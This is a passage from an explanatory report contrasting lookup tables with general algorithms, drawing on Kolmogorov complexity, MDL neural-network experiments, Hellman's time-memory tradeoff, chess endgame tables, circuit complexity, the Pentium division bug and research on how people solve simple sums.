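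One reply is to fix the language before looking at the table. The counting argument applies to the invented language too, so it can shorten only a tiny fraction of tables, and its designer had to know which table to favour. If someone chooses the language afterwards, we can require them to describe it in a language fixed earlier and add the length of that description, which brings back the million bits. This reply works well against languages invented to win the argument, but it gives no reason to prefer one ordinary programming language over another. Switching between ordinary languages could eliminate a difference between 480 and 500 bits, but not one between 480 and 87,000.

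Another reply is to compare how the table and the program grow. A table for addition modulo m has m² entries, so it takes about 10 million bits for m = 1,000 and about 20 trillion for m = 1,000,000. In the program, only the digits of the modulus change. The gap in length therefore keeps growing and eventually exceeds any constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same contrast between a table of p² pairs and one shared operation.

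This argument is decisive once someone has specified the task for every size. But a single table belongs to many families. The table for modulus 113 could be part of a series in which every larger modulus has a random table, and no short program would generate that series. This is close to Kripke's problem, because the entries in one table do not determine the larger tables. If the task stops at 113, there is no growth to examine, so one has to rely on the first reply.

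### A rule and its exceptions

Many lists of answers are mostly regular but have some irregular entries. Grünwald and Vitányi compare them to astronomical observations, which one can describe by stating the laws of gravity and then listing the measurement errors. The first part of such a two-part description contains the pattern, and the second contains the rest.

If someone replaces some answers in the table for addition modulo 113 with random wrong ones, the new table can be described by the addition rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 20.5 bits, with 13.6 for its location and 6.8 for its answer. If the rule and the code that reads the list take 1,000 bits, a description with 100 exceptions takes about 3,000 bits, compared with 87,000 for the full table. The description stays shorter than the full table up to about 4,200 exceptions, or a third of the entries.

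This number depends on how one writes the list of exceptions, so it doesn't mark a fixed point where a rule with exceptions becomes a table. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* describes a shorter encoding, which numbers every way to choose d items out of m and gives only the number of the right one. With this method, 4,200 exceptions take about 40,000 bits instead of 86,000, and the break-even point moves to around 12,000 exceptions. By then the rule is right for only about 700 of the 12,769 pairs, but it still saves space because a random table would agree with it on only about 113. So any rule that does sufficiently better than chance shortens the description.

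Exceptions may also follow their own pattern. A program that only adds gives 6,328 wrong answers, and listing them one by one would take about 129,000 bits, more than the complete table. The instruction to subtract 113 when the sum is 113 or more corrects them all.

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate pattern from exceptions without choosing a rule in advance. One first describes a set of strings that includes the data, then specifies which member of the set the data are. A simple set tends to be large, so picking out one member takes many bits. For each limit on the complexity of the set, the *structure function* gives the fewest bits the second step can take.

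For the table with 100 random exceptions, a very low limit allows only simple sets such as "all tables of this size", and the second step takes 87,000 bits. Once the limit is high enough to state the rule, the set can be all tables that differ from modular addition in exactly 100 places, and the second step takes only about 1,500 bits. After that, each extra bit in the first step saves only about one bit in the second, because the extra bits just specify, one at a time, exceptions that the second step would otherwise have to specify. For the unaltered table, the function drops straight to about zero. For a random table, it declines steadily from the start, without a sudden drop.

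Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, at every complexity limit, the set that gives the shortest two-part description of the data is also the best explanation available at that limit. This makes the division between rule and exceptions much less arbitrary than a break-even point. They also show that the graph of the structure function can take essentially any shape, within some obvious constraints, so some lists have several partial rules and no clean division. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the structure function describes a list of answers, regardless of which device produced them.

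### Short programs that fail on new inputs

A short program that fails outside a limited range is easy to write. A table that covers only pairs of numbers below 57, the sums that Kripke's imaginary speaker had already encountered, holds 3,249 answers and takes about 22,000 bits. A compressed version that regenerates those answers with a loop takes a few hundred bits. It reproduces every entry but gives no answer for the other 9,520 pairs in the full table for addition modulo 113.

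The two versions of the subtracting program are another example. In Python, the version that fails on large numbers is three letters shorter than the version that always works, because it uses "if" instead of "while". The expression (a+b)%113 also always works and is shorter than both, but only because Python's designers included a remainder symbol.

A preference for short programs rules out many strange functions. In an ordinary programming language, quus takes longer to write than plus because the program must also check whether either number is 57 or more and, if so, return 5. A sceptic could reply by choosing a language in which quus is the basic operation. Answering this again requires fixing the language in advance.

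Some experiments have tested whether preferring short descriptions helps neural networks find exact rules. The usual method is *minimum description length*, which minimizes the length of the network plus the length of the data encoded with its help. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They found that the theoretically correct network was an optimum of description length but not of the usual training objectives.

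Abudy and colleagues extended this to six artificial languages. They started from networks that solved each task perfectly, then ran a search that makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. For the language of a's and b's, when the score was description length, the search ended with a network of 139 bits, as long as the perfect one, and its error on test strings was within 0.1% of the theoretical optimum. With a standard penalty on large weights instead, the network grew to 600 bits and its error rose to 11.4% above the optimum.

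With limited data, the shortest description can be an approximation even when the exact rule is available, as the results for two of the harder languages show. For strings of correctly matched brackets of two kinds, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test error was 2.0% above the optimum, which is a flawed solution by the standard Abudy and colleagues set. The new network was 252 bits smaller and fitted the training data only about 9 bits worse, so its total description was shorter. For a tiny fragment of English, the search likewise replaced an 870-bit network with a 414-bit one whose test error was also 2.0% above the optimum.

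Experiments also suggest that networks become simpler when they start to generalize. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) used compression to estimate the complexity of networks during training on modular multiplication. Complexity rose while a network memorized its examples and fell as its answers to unseen examples became correct. A network trained without regularization (a penalty that discourages needless complexity) stayed complex and never generalized. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports similar drops in transformers, but presents the link with compression as a hypothesis. In modular arithmetic, the unseen examples come from the same finite table as the training examples, so these results do not concern larger numbers.

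In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks that also holds out-of-distribution. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive, which ordinary training does not literally do. The limit also applies to total error and still allows some errors, so it does not guarantee that a short program found in training will extrapolate.

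### Pseudorandom functions

In 1950 Turing described a small program on a computer in Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict the answer to a number they had not tried. A complete table of its replies would need 10¹⁶ rows.

In cryptography, a *pseudorandom function* is a function selected from a family by a short secret key. According to Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions*, anyone with the key must be able to calculate the answers quickly, while someone without it, who can only choose inputs and see the answers, must have no efficient way to tell the function from a random table. A random table with k-bit inputs and l-bit answers takes l × 2ᵏ bits, whereas the key may have only a few hundred.

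In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1984), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function. Their method needs a generator that turns a random string into one twice as long that looks equally random. The method applies the generator to the key, splits the result into two halves, and uses the first bit of the input to choose which half to keep. It then repeats these steps on the kept half for each remaining bit of the input. The last half kept is the function's output.

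Like the NAND circuit for reading a table, the pseudorandom function uses each input bit to select one half of the remaining answers. But the function computes its answer instead of reading it from 2ᵏ stored ones. For a 20-bit input, it computes one of 1,048,576 answers in 20 steps.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP. Modern cryptography already relies on the assumption that they do exist.

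If it is true, no efficient test of behaviour can reliably separate short programs from random tables. Efficient learning from examples fails too. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that a number of examples proportional to the length of the key contains enough information to predict nearly all the other answers. But an efficient learner that made those predictions could be used to tell the function from a random one, which the definition rules out.

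Finzi and colleagues prove a matching result for pseudorandom generators, using two-part descriptions with a limit on running time. Their measure of structure, *epiplexity*, is the length of the program in the shortest such description. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, this length is close to a small constant, and nearly all the bits count as random. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is low, however, because that measure has no time limit and the generator and its starting string together make a short program for the whole output.

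An investigator who knows a program's size can sometimes tell that it is calculating its answers rather than looking them up, even when the answers alone would not show this. Suppose a box has 10,000 bits of program and no other source of information, and it has given consistent answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions. The answers pass every efficient test for randomness. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that size, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers. The box has no room to store 100,000 independent answers, so it must be calculating them, even if nobody can work out how.

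## Mathematical results on time, memory and precomputation

A program's length does not indicate how long it takes to run. Suppose a cipher encrypts one fixed message differently under each of N possible keys, and a codebreaker wants to find the key from the encrypted message. A very short program can try every key in turn, which takes up to N encryptions. The codebreaker could instead prepare a table that gives the key for each possible encrypted message. Looking up a key then takes about one step, but the table has N entries. Both methods find the same key, so which one is wasteful depends on whether we measure program length or running time.

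Making the table also takes N encryptions, but the codebreaker does them earlier. Doing work before the input arrives and storing the results is called *precomputation*.

### Hellman's tradeoff

Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, treated exhaustive search and table lookup as two extremes and found a method that lies between them. It uses a function f that encrypts the fixed message under a key and then shortens the result to the length of a key, so that each output of f can serve as its next input. The method has four steps:

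1. In advance, choose m random keys and apply f to each of them t times, which gives m chains of keys.
2. Store only the first and last key of each chain and discard the rest.
3. When an encrypted message arrives, shorten it in the same way. If the result is not the last key of a stored chain, apply f and check again, up to t times.
4. When it matches, go back to the start of that chain and recompute it. The key just before the shortened message is usually the answer.

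Sometimes the match is a false alarm because the search has merged with a chain that does not contain the key. The search then continues.

Longer or more numerous chains stop helping once they begin to run into one another, since two chains that reach the same key are identical from then on. Hellman shows that this happens when mt² exceeds N. A table at that limit covers roughly one key in t, so the codebreaker needs about t tables, each with a different way of shortening the result. Altogether they hold M = mt pairs of keys, and searching them takes T = t² operations. Since mt² = N,

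T × M² = t² × m²t² = N².

If m and t both equal the cube root of N, time and memory are both N^(2/3). For a million keys, that means 100 tables of 100 chains each, which require 10,000 stored pairs and about 10,000 operations. Exhaustive search would take a million operations, and a full lookup table would store a million pairs. These figures leave out constant factors, and covering most of the keys may take several times as many tables. Hellman tested the method on a version of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) reduced to 1,024 keys and found that 20 tables of ten chains contained 81.3% of them. For the full cipher, he estimated that a $4 million machine would need about a year of precomputation. It could then find 100 keys a day at about $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search.

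With t = 1 this is a complete table, and each increase in t reduces the memory needed but adds time. As with the 63 programs that Blass and colleagues described, no single step turns lookup into calculation. Each stored pair covers about t keys, nearly all of which are not themselves in memory.

Codebreakers still use rainbow tables, a later version of the method. Naor and Sieradzki's *Prism Tables* (2026) reports that the security company Mandiant released a set in January 2026 for recovering the DES keys of an outdated login protocol. The paper also improves the tradeoff by a factor of log N, using compact filters that let a search abandon most false trails early. In its experiments, the filters reduced the number of evaluations of f by a factor of 1.9 to 3.

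Nobody knows how much further improvement is possible. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that T × M must be at least about N, which would allow time and memory of √N each. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) reached Yao's limit, but only for very short searches, which need nearly as much memory as the full table. For AES-128, a widely used cipher, *The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) calculates that the best known method takes about 2⁸⁶ steps, while Yao's limit would allow about 2⁶⁴.

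All these results assume that the codebreaker can run f but knows nothing about its structure. Structure can make the tradeoff much better. Hellman points out that if f passed through all N keys in a single cycle, one could store keys √N steps apart along it and need only √N time and memory. For addition modulo 113 there is hardly any tradeoff, because one can undo "add 5" by subtracting 5, which takes almost no time or memory.

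### Chess endgame tables

Chess players use very large endgame tables every day. Each table lists every position with a given small number of pieces and records whether the player to move will win, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly. A program makes the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which a player can give checkmate in one move, then every position in which all the opponent's moves lead to one of those, and so on. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw.

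| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size in the most compact common format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

The eight-piece estimate comes from a programmer who posts as syzygy. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), he or she does not expect anyone to complete that table soon. The chess site Lichess describes a partial table in *Op1*. It takes up 63 tebibytes and contains eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice. Counterfactual coverage therefore depends on whether one counts all possible inputs equally or weights them by likelihood.

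The program that builds a chess endgame table by working backwards is a general algorithm, because the same method would work for any number of pieces, given enough time and memory. The seven-piece table it produces contains the same answers for positions with up to seven pieces, but doesn't help with most eight-piece positions. The program is also tiny compared with the table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Players still store the 18.4-terabyte table because rerunning the program during a game would take far too long.

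Compressing a lookup table can bring back some of the calculation. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues compared formats for positions with three to five pieces. The most compact format, Syzygy, was about 300 times smaller than a plain table and about 13 times slower to read. If a position allows a capture, Syzygy may store a wrong result because the wrong result compresses better. The program reading the table then works out the right result by searching through the captures.

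But a smaller table does not have to be much slower. Gomboc and colleagues also used a standard machine-learning method to build a branching series of questions about the position, then merged identical branches. The result used about 1/37 as much memory as the plain table and was only 10% slower. They say they wanted compression rather than generalization, since the training data already included every position.

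### One program or many circuits

Computer scientists call a computation *uniform* if a single program handles inputs of every length. In *non-uniform* computation, each input length has its own circuit, and the circuits can be unrelated. A general algorithm, as defined here, must be uniform.

Non-uniform computation, which allows a different circuit for each input length, can do things that no program can. Suppose all computer programs are in a numbered list, and the task, given an input of length n, is to answer 1 if program number n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The answer is the same for all inputs of a given length, so a circuit for that length can ignore its input and output a constant. But no single program can perform the task for every length, because Turing proved that no program can decide in general which programs halt. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) mention in *Circuit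 Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* that undecidable problems can have small circuits in this way. The series of circuits is a lookup table with one entry per input length, and no algorithm could fill in the whole table.

When the input length is fixed, the question is how many gates a circuit needs. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov showed in 1965 that every such function has a circuit of about that size. Shannon proved his result by counting circuits. A circuit is specified by the type of each gate and the two signals that feed it, so if the number of gates is much smaller than 2ⁿ/n, there are too few different circuits for all the functions. *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) gives an upper bound of 2ⁿ/n × (1 + 3 log n/n) gates for the hardest function,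 apart from smaller terms.

For n = 20, 2ⁿ/n is about 52,000 gates, whereas the textbook circuit that selects one of 2ⁿ stored answers takes about four million. Lupanov's circuit saves gates but doesn't compress the table. Naming the two signals that feed each gate takes a number of bits roughly proportional to n, so a full description of the circuit is about as long as the table, within a small constant factor.

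Addition modulo 113 has 14 input bits, so 2ⁿ/n is about 1,170 gates per output bit. The formula is not very accurate for such short inputs, but an adder with fewer than 200 gates for all seven output bits is clearly far smaller than is typical.

### Networks of fixed size

A trained network with a fixed set of inputs is a circuit for one input length, so it is non-uniform. For example, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained cannot take the number 113 as an input. Being limited to one input length doesn't make the network a lookup table, because the adder with fewer than 200 gates has the same limit.

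The type of network also doesn't determine whether it implements a general algorithm or a lookup table. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) shows how to turn essentially any circuit into a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, by replacing each gate with a small group of neurons that computes the same function exactly. The method works equally well on an adder and on a circuit that selects stored answers.

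A feedforward network has no loops, so every repetition of a step needs its own neurons. Kratsios and colleagues describe this as exchanging running time for network size. In such a network, the program's instruction to subtract 113 "for as long as" the sum is too large becomes a fixed number of "if" steps in a row. With ten of them, the network is right for sums up to 1,242 and wrong for larger ones. A language model is less restricted because it runs the same weights again for each new token and takes its earlier output as input, so it can take more steps on longer problems until its context window is full.

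The training program, unlike the network, can be uniform. The same code can train a network for another modulus, much as the same chess program can produce tables for more pieces. However, training does not guarantee right answers the way the chess program does.

### Aaronson's conversation table

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses a table much like Blockhead's to argue instead that a program that gives one person's replies exists in the mathematical sense. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, so Aaronson assumes that 10²⁰ bits of conversation would always be enough. A table of the person's replies in every conversation up to that length would be as impossible to build as Blockhead's, but it would be finite, which is enough for the program to exist in this sense.

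Aaronson is responding to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer could match human mathematicians. Since a finite table can match anyone's behaviour, Aaronson concludes that such arguments must concern resources rather than what is computable. A critic could claim that any program that passes Turing's test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the giant table is essentially the best option. If true, this would be a real obstacle, but Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it, and little hope of proving it when nobody has proved even that P differs from NP.

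Some philosophers go further and use the same gap to decide which systems have minds. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle's critics reply that the example makes people imagine something like a giant table, which would indeed understand nothing. They argue that a compact, efficient program would be different, because it could be that small only if it contained concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting. It implies that, of two systems with identical behaviour, one could be conscious because the resources it needs grow polynomially (like n² or n³) and the other not, because the resources it needs grow exponentially (like 2ⁿ). He says he is reluctant to take a position on the matter.

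Another, technical reason for caution is that any single finite size is compatible with both kinds of growth, as with the tables for larger and larger moduli. Rates of growth can also mislead in practice. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He answers the objection in a footnote, saying that it is unclear whether Turing's test makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations, since human capacities are finite, but that to the extent that it does, he is interested in how the resources grow.

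The argument about tables does not depend on growth rates, despite the large concession in the first half of that answer. Aaronson counts a program as efficient if a physical system with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could plausibly run it. A table with around 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries fails that test, whatever the table's size at other lengths. So absolute size alone rules out a complete table, such as Blockhead's, in any real system. This does not show that a brain or a language model contains a general algorithm, since a large collection of partial rules could also fit in one.

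### The dispute over universal plans

Robot planning researchers had a similar argument in 1989. Several had proposed that designers analyse all possible situations beforehand, so that a robot could look up what to do. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg defined a *universal plan* as a function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, and argued that such plans are generally too large to store.

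His argument is a version of Shannon's count. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. Comparing the number of plans with the number of circuits shows that the number of gates the average plan needs grows exponentially with n. This is true even if the robot only has to decide whether to perform a single action. By the Shannon–Lupanov formula, a typical single-action plan for 40 sensors needs about 27 billion gates.

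One of Ginsberg's examples is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. Nils Nilsson had made a universal plan for this task, but he gave the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg objects that these sensors were designed specifically for the problem. The sensors did the calculation instead of the plan, just as the decoder can do it for one of Harwood's compressed tables.

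Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", and David Chapman replied that the counting argument does not apply to structured domains. Ginsberg had partly anticipated this. He grants that a particular plan may need far fewer gates than the average, but says that Schoppers must show that the plans robots need are among these. He also admits that his argument seems to prove too much, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He exempts planning programs because people manage to solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", which works only if the world is fairly predictable.

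The count is correct for arbitrary plans, but Schoppers and Chapman are right that useful plans need not be arbitrary. A plan that is compact because it exploits regularities in its domain uses the same gates for many situations, so it is not the kind of table Ginsberg was attacking. He did not object to storing responses to likely situations, as long as the robot could make a new plan when something unexpected happened. The partial eight-piece chess table is useful for the same reason.

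### Logical depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, a measure of how much work went into a list of answers. Gate counts and program length do not measure this. In a simplified version, a string's depth is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance of s bits lets a slightly longer program count if it is much faster. A program that contains the whole string and just prints it would be fast, but if the string has a pattern, that program is too long to qualify.

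| List of answers | Shortest known program | Its running time | Work stored in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Very short | A fraction of a second | Almost none |
| A million random answers | As long as the list | The time it takes to print | None |
| Results of a million seven-piece chess positions, chosen by a simple rule | Short | Very long | A great deal |

A short program can replace either the addition list or the chess list, so the two are alike in program length. In depth, however, the addition list is more like the random one, because neither contains the results of a long calculation. A program can rebuild a lost addition list almost immediately, but rebuilding the chess list requires repeating most of the original calculation.

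The example uses a million chess positions because depth can be misleading for a complete table. Any program takes a long time to print a very long list, even if each answer is easy. Working backwards also spreads the work across all the positions. The programmer syzygy computed an eight-piece table for four knights against two rooks, with about 567 billion positions, in 5 hours and 40 minutes, or nearly 28 million positions a second. The work per entry is small if one wants every entry but very large if one wants only a few, because the method has to analyse many other positions first.

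No program can calculate logical depth in general, and nobody has proved that the chess list is deep. There might be a short, fast rule for seven-piece endings that no one has found. Depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, describes the list rather than the machine, so the machine's speed and memory are better evidence of whether it stores its answers or works them out. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what a chess program can search during a game. If a machine instantly gives the right result for such positions, it is probably using stored results, unless it uses a shortcut that nobody knows about.

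## Calculators and people whose procedures are known

A pupil who adds 47 and 38 on paper adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 and writes 8, which gives 85. The pupil knows by heart that 7 + 8 is 15. There are 100 such digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and with a rule for carrying they are enough to add any two whole numbers. A table listing the sum of every pair of numbers of up to six digits would need a trillion entries.

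Column addition is therefore a lookup table at the level of digits and a general algorithm at the level of numbers. If the pupil has wrongly learned that 7 + 8 is 14, the mistake causes systematic errors, as the deleted subtraction did in the program for addition modulo 113. About a tenth of all sums of ten-digit numbers come out wrong, and each affected column makes the total too small by 1, 10, 100 or another power of ten.

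A pupil who works out 7 + 8 by counting on from seven still relies on memory, because she has to know by heart which number comes after which. Likewise, a NAND gate amounts to a table with four rows, and a Turing machine's program is a finite table that lists what to do for each combination of state and symbol. Any procedure is ultimately made up of steps that a person or machine performs without working them out.

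### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, also used a small table inside a repeated procedure. In October 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong answer for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. Intel eventually replaced the faulty chips at a cost of $475 million. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, worked out what the table contained by examining the transistors under a microscope.

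The Pentium used SRT division, which resembles long division in base 4 but allows negative digits. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) describes it as a loop. The variable p starts as the number to be divided, and d is the divisor, with both numbers scaled to lie between 1 and 2.

1. Choose a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 so that p − qd lies between −⅔d and ⅔d.
2. Record q as the next digit of the answer.
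3. Replace p with 4(p − qd) and start again.

After step 3, p lies between −8/3 d and 8/3 d. Step 1 can find a suitable digit for any p in that range, so the loop can produce as many digits as needed. Each round divides the largest possible remaining error by four. This proves the method works, provided step 1 never chooses an unsuitable digit.

Because digits can be negative, the loop can write the same quotient in more than one way. For 1.875 ÷ 1, it can produce 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 or 2 + 0/4 − 2/16. Since two digits sometimes work equally well, the chip can choose q from rough values of p and d. It uses seven bits of p and four bits of d to look up the digit in a table with 2¹¹, or 2,048, cells.

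Five cells that should have held 2 held 0. When the chip read one of them, p jumped to about ten times d. The remaining digits can make up at most 8/3 d, even if they are all 2s, so the answer stayed wrong. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that the method can correct such mistakes. The method allows either digit when two are suitable, but 0 was not suitable for these cells.

Intel blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end.

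A division to 64 bits takes about 32 lookups, so if the chip read all 2,048 cells equally often, the five bad ones would spoil about 7% of divisions and the fault would have been obvious. Only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. Edelman proves that the chip could reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor had six ones in a row in its fifth to tenth binary places. In decimal terms, the scaled divisor had to lie less than 1/1024 below 1.125, 1.3125, 1.5, 1.6875 or 1.875. Nicely's divisor, which is about 1.49999997 when scaled, meets that condition. About one divisor in 200 does, and nearly all divisions by those divisors still came out right.

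The error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and at worst in the fourth significant digit. A billion random test divisions would have had only about a one in ten chance of revealing an error.

### Whether the chip had a general algorithm

The chip did not meet the strict definition, because some of its answers were wrong. Even a correct chip would not quite have met it, since it would have handled only numbers of a fixed length. But SRT division itself is a general algorithm, and the same 2,048 cells, if filled correctly, work for numbers of any length.

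The faulty chip still computed its answers, including the wrong ones, rather than looking them up in a table of quotients. Such a table would need an entry for every pair of 64-bit numbers, or about 10³⁸ entries. The chip gave the same wrong answer every time someone repeated the division. It was running a procedure for a function that differs from division on a tiny fraction of inputs, rather like Kripke's quus, although here nobody doubts which function the designers intended.

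The errors also revealed the procedure. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, studied divisions that failed and noticed that most of the divisors fitted one formula. From the formula he inferred that the chip worked in base 4, and from the rarity of the failures he inferred what kind of adder it used. He then built a simulation that matched the Pentium's behaviour and identified the faulty cells. Edelman points out that where two digits are equally suitable, correct answers cannot show which one the chip chose. People know what the table holds in the five bad columns only because of the bug. (Shirriff has since read the rest from the transistors.)

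Even the Pentium's table was partly a calculation. It used a grid of logic with 112 rows instead of storing 2,048 separate digits. Each row recognized a pattern of input bits, and one row could fill 64 cells of the table. No particular transistors corresponded to the five missing entries. Harwood's test for a table is whether one can point to the row for a given input, and this table would fail it.

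Intel corrected the five cells and also put a 2 in every unused cell of the table. This smoothed the jagged edge of the region and shrank the grid to only 74 rows. So the correct table had a shorter description than the faulty one, much as plus has a shorter program than quus.

### Practice and memory

People can also replace a calculation with stored answers. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argues that this is how practice makes a task automatic. Each time someone solves a problem, memory keeps a separate record of it. When the problem comes up again, calculation and retrieval from memory start together, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Retrieval tends to get faster as records accumulate, because any one of them can supply the answer, so the answer comes from memory more often. In this report's terms, practice builds a lookup table for the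 practised problems, while the algorithm remains available for the rest.

To test this, Logan and Stuart Klapp gave people an unfamiliar task in 1991, checking sums such as A + 2 = C. At first each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the response time, as expected if people were counting. After 12 sessions it added 45 milliseconds. Practice on one half of the alphabet helped little with the other half, which suggests that people had learned individual answers rather than become better at counting. Timothy Rickard reported a similar result in 1997. In made-up arithmetic tasks, people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. But his results did not fit Logan's race model, because the speed-up followed the predicted curve only within each strategy, not overall.

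For years, children mix remembering sums with working them out. Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed in 1984 that a child's memory links each sum to several possible answers, right and wrong, with different strengths. If the link to one answer is strong enough, the child gives that answer. Otherwise the child searches memory again and, after a limited number of attempts, switches to another method, such as counting. The link to the resulting answer then grows stronger, even if the answer is wrong. Siegler and Eric Jenkins later found that one child may use several strategies for the same problem. A child asked for 3 + 5 might count all eight fingers one day, count up three from five another day, and remember the answer on a third.

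### Whether adults count small sums

Most psychologists believe that adults remember the answers to sums like 3 + 4, but this is still in dispute. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-graders took about 410 ms longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, which fits counting on from the larger one. Adults took only 20 ms longer per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting. They suggested that adults usually remember the answer but count in about 5% of cases, which would add an average of about 20 ms per unit if adults count at the children's speed.

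Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that adults solve very small sums by counting, so fast that they mistake it for remembering. They timed 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each, and asked separately how people had solved them. The main analysis used 51 people who said they remembered nearly all the small sums. When both numbers were 4 or less and different from each other, people took 46 ms longer for each extra unit in the total. The total made no significant difference to the time for sums between 7 and 10 with at least one number above 4, excluding those with a 1 or two equal numbers. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that people scan quickly along a mental number line, but only for quantities small enough to hold in attention at once, up to about four items.

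Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, object that 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long if people count up to the total, but in the same data 1 + 4 was 48 ms faster. They also argue that response times rise steadily past the supposed limit of 4, and that a model in which similar sums interfere with one another in memory predicts the times for the very small sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, reply that the steady rise appears only if one leaves out the sums that come to 9 and 10. They add that the interference model wrongly predicts a similar rise for the larger sums. Their reply addresses the limit of 4 but doesn't explain why 1 + 4 is faster than 2 + 3.

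Experiments on learning have not settled the matter. In *A Computational Model of Counting along a Mental Line* (Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues, 2021), 19 students memorized an invented order of letters and practised adding to them for 15 sessions. The extra time per step fell from 760 ms to 82 ms but did not disappear. From the fifth session on, adding 5 took no longer than adding 4, which suggests that the students had begun to memorize the longest calculations first.

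Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, found a similar pattern in 98 children aged 8 to 15. The children took longer as the total rose when both numbers were between 2 and 4, but not for larger sums. The oldest children also answered the very small sums faster if the plus sign appeared 150 ms before the numbers, as if it had started a procedure. But Andras and Macizo Soria (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, found that larger totals took longer for both age groups in a sample of 61 first- and sixth-graders, except that sixth-graders no longer showed the effect when the two numbers were equal. They conclude that children move from counting to memory. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) presents an intermediate account, in which a model selects the method with the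 shorter predicted time and still uses both counting and memory at the end of training.

Response times alone probably cannot decide this, because both theories can explain a rise of 20 to 50 ms per unit. Transfer is a better test, because practice at a shared step should help with every problem that uses it, whereas practice with one stored answer should help only with that problem. Jamie Campbell and a colleague found in 2014 that practising sums like 4 + 3 did not speed up sums like 3 + 2, although practising some sums of the form 0 + N sped up others of that form. This favours memory for sums without a zero, but not conclusively, since adults may have counted small numbers so often that a little more practice makes no difference.

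If the counting theory is right, people calculate only the smallest sums and look up the rest. Storing an answer saves more time when the calculation is long, as with Hellman's tables. Under this theory, the calculation covers fewer sums than the memorized table, so calculating an answer does not by itself make a method general. An adult who adds 346 and 247 on paper uses the same column-by-column algorithm whether or not the theory is right.

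### Gallistel and King on brains

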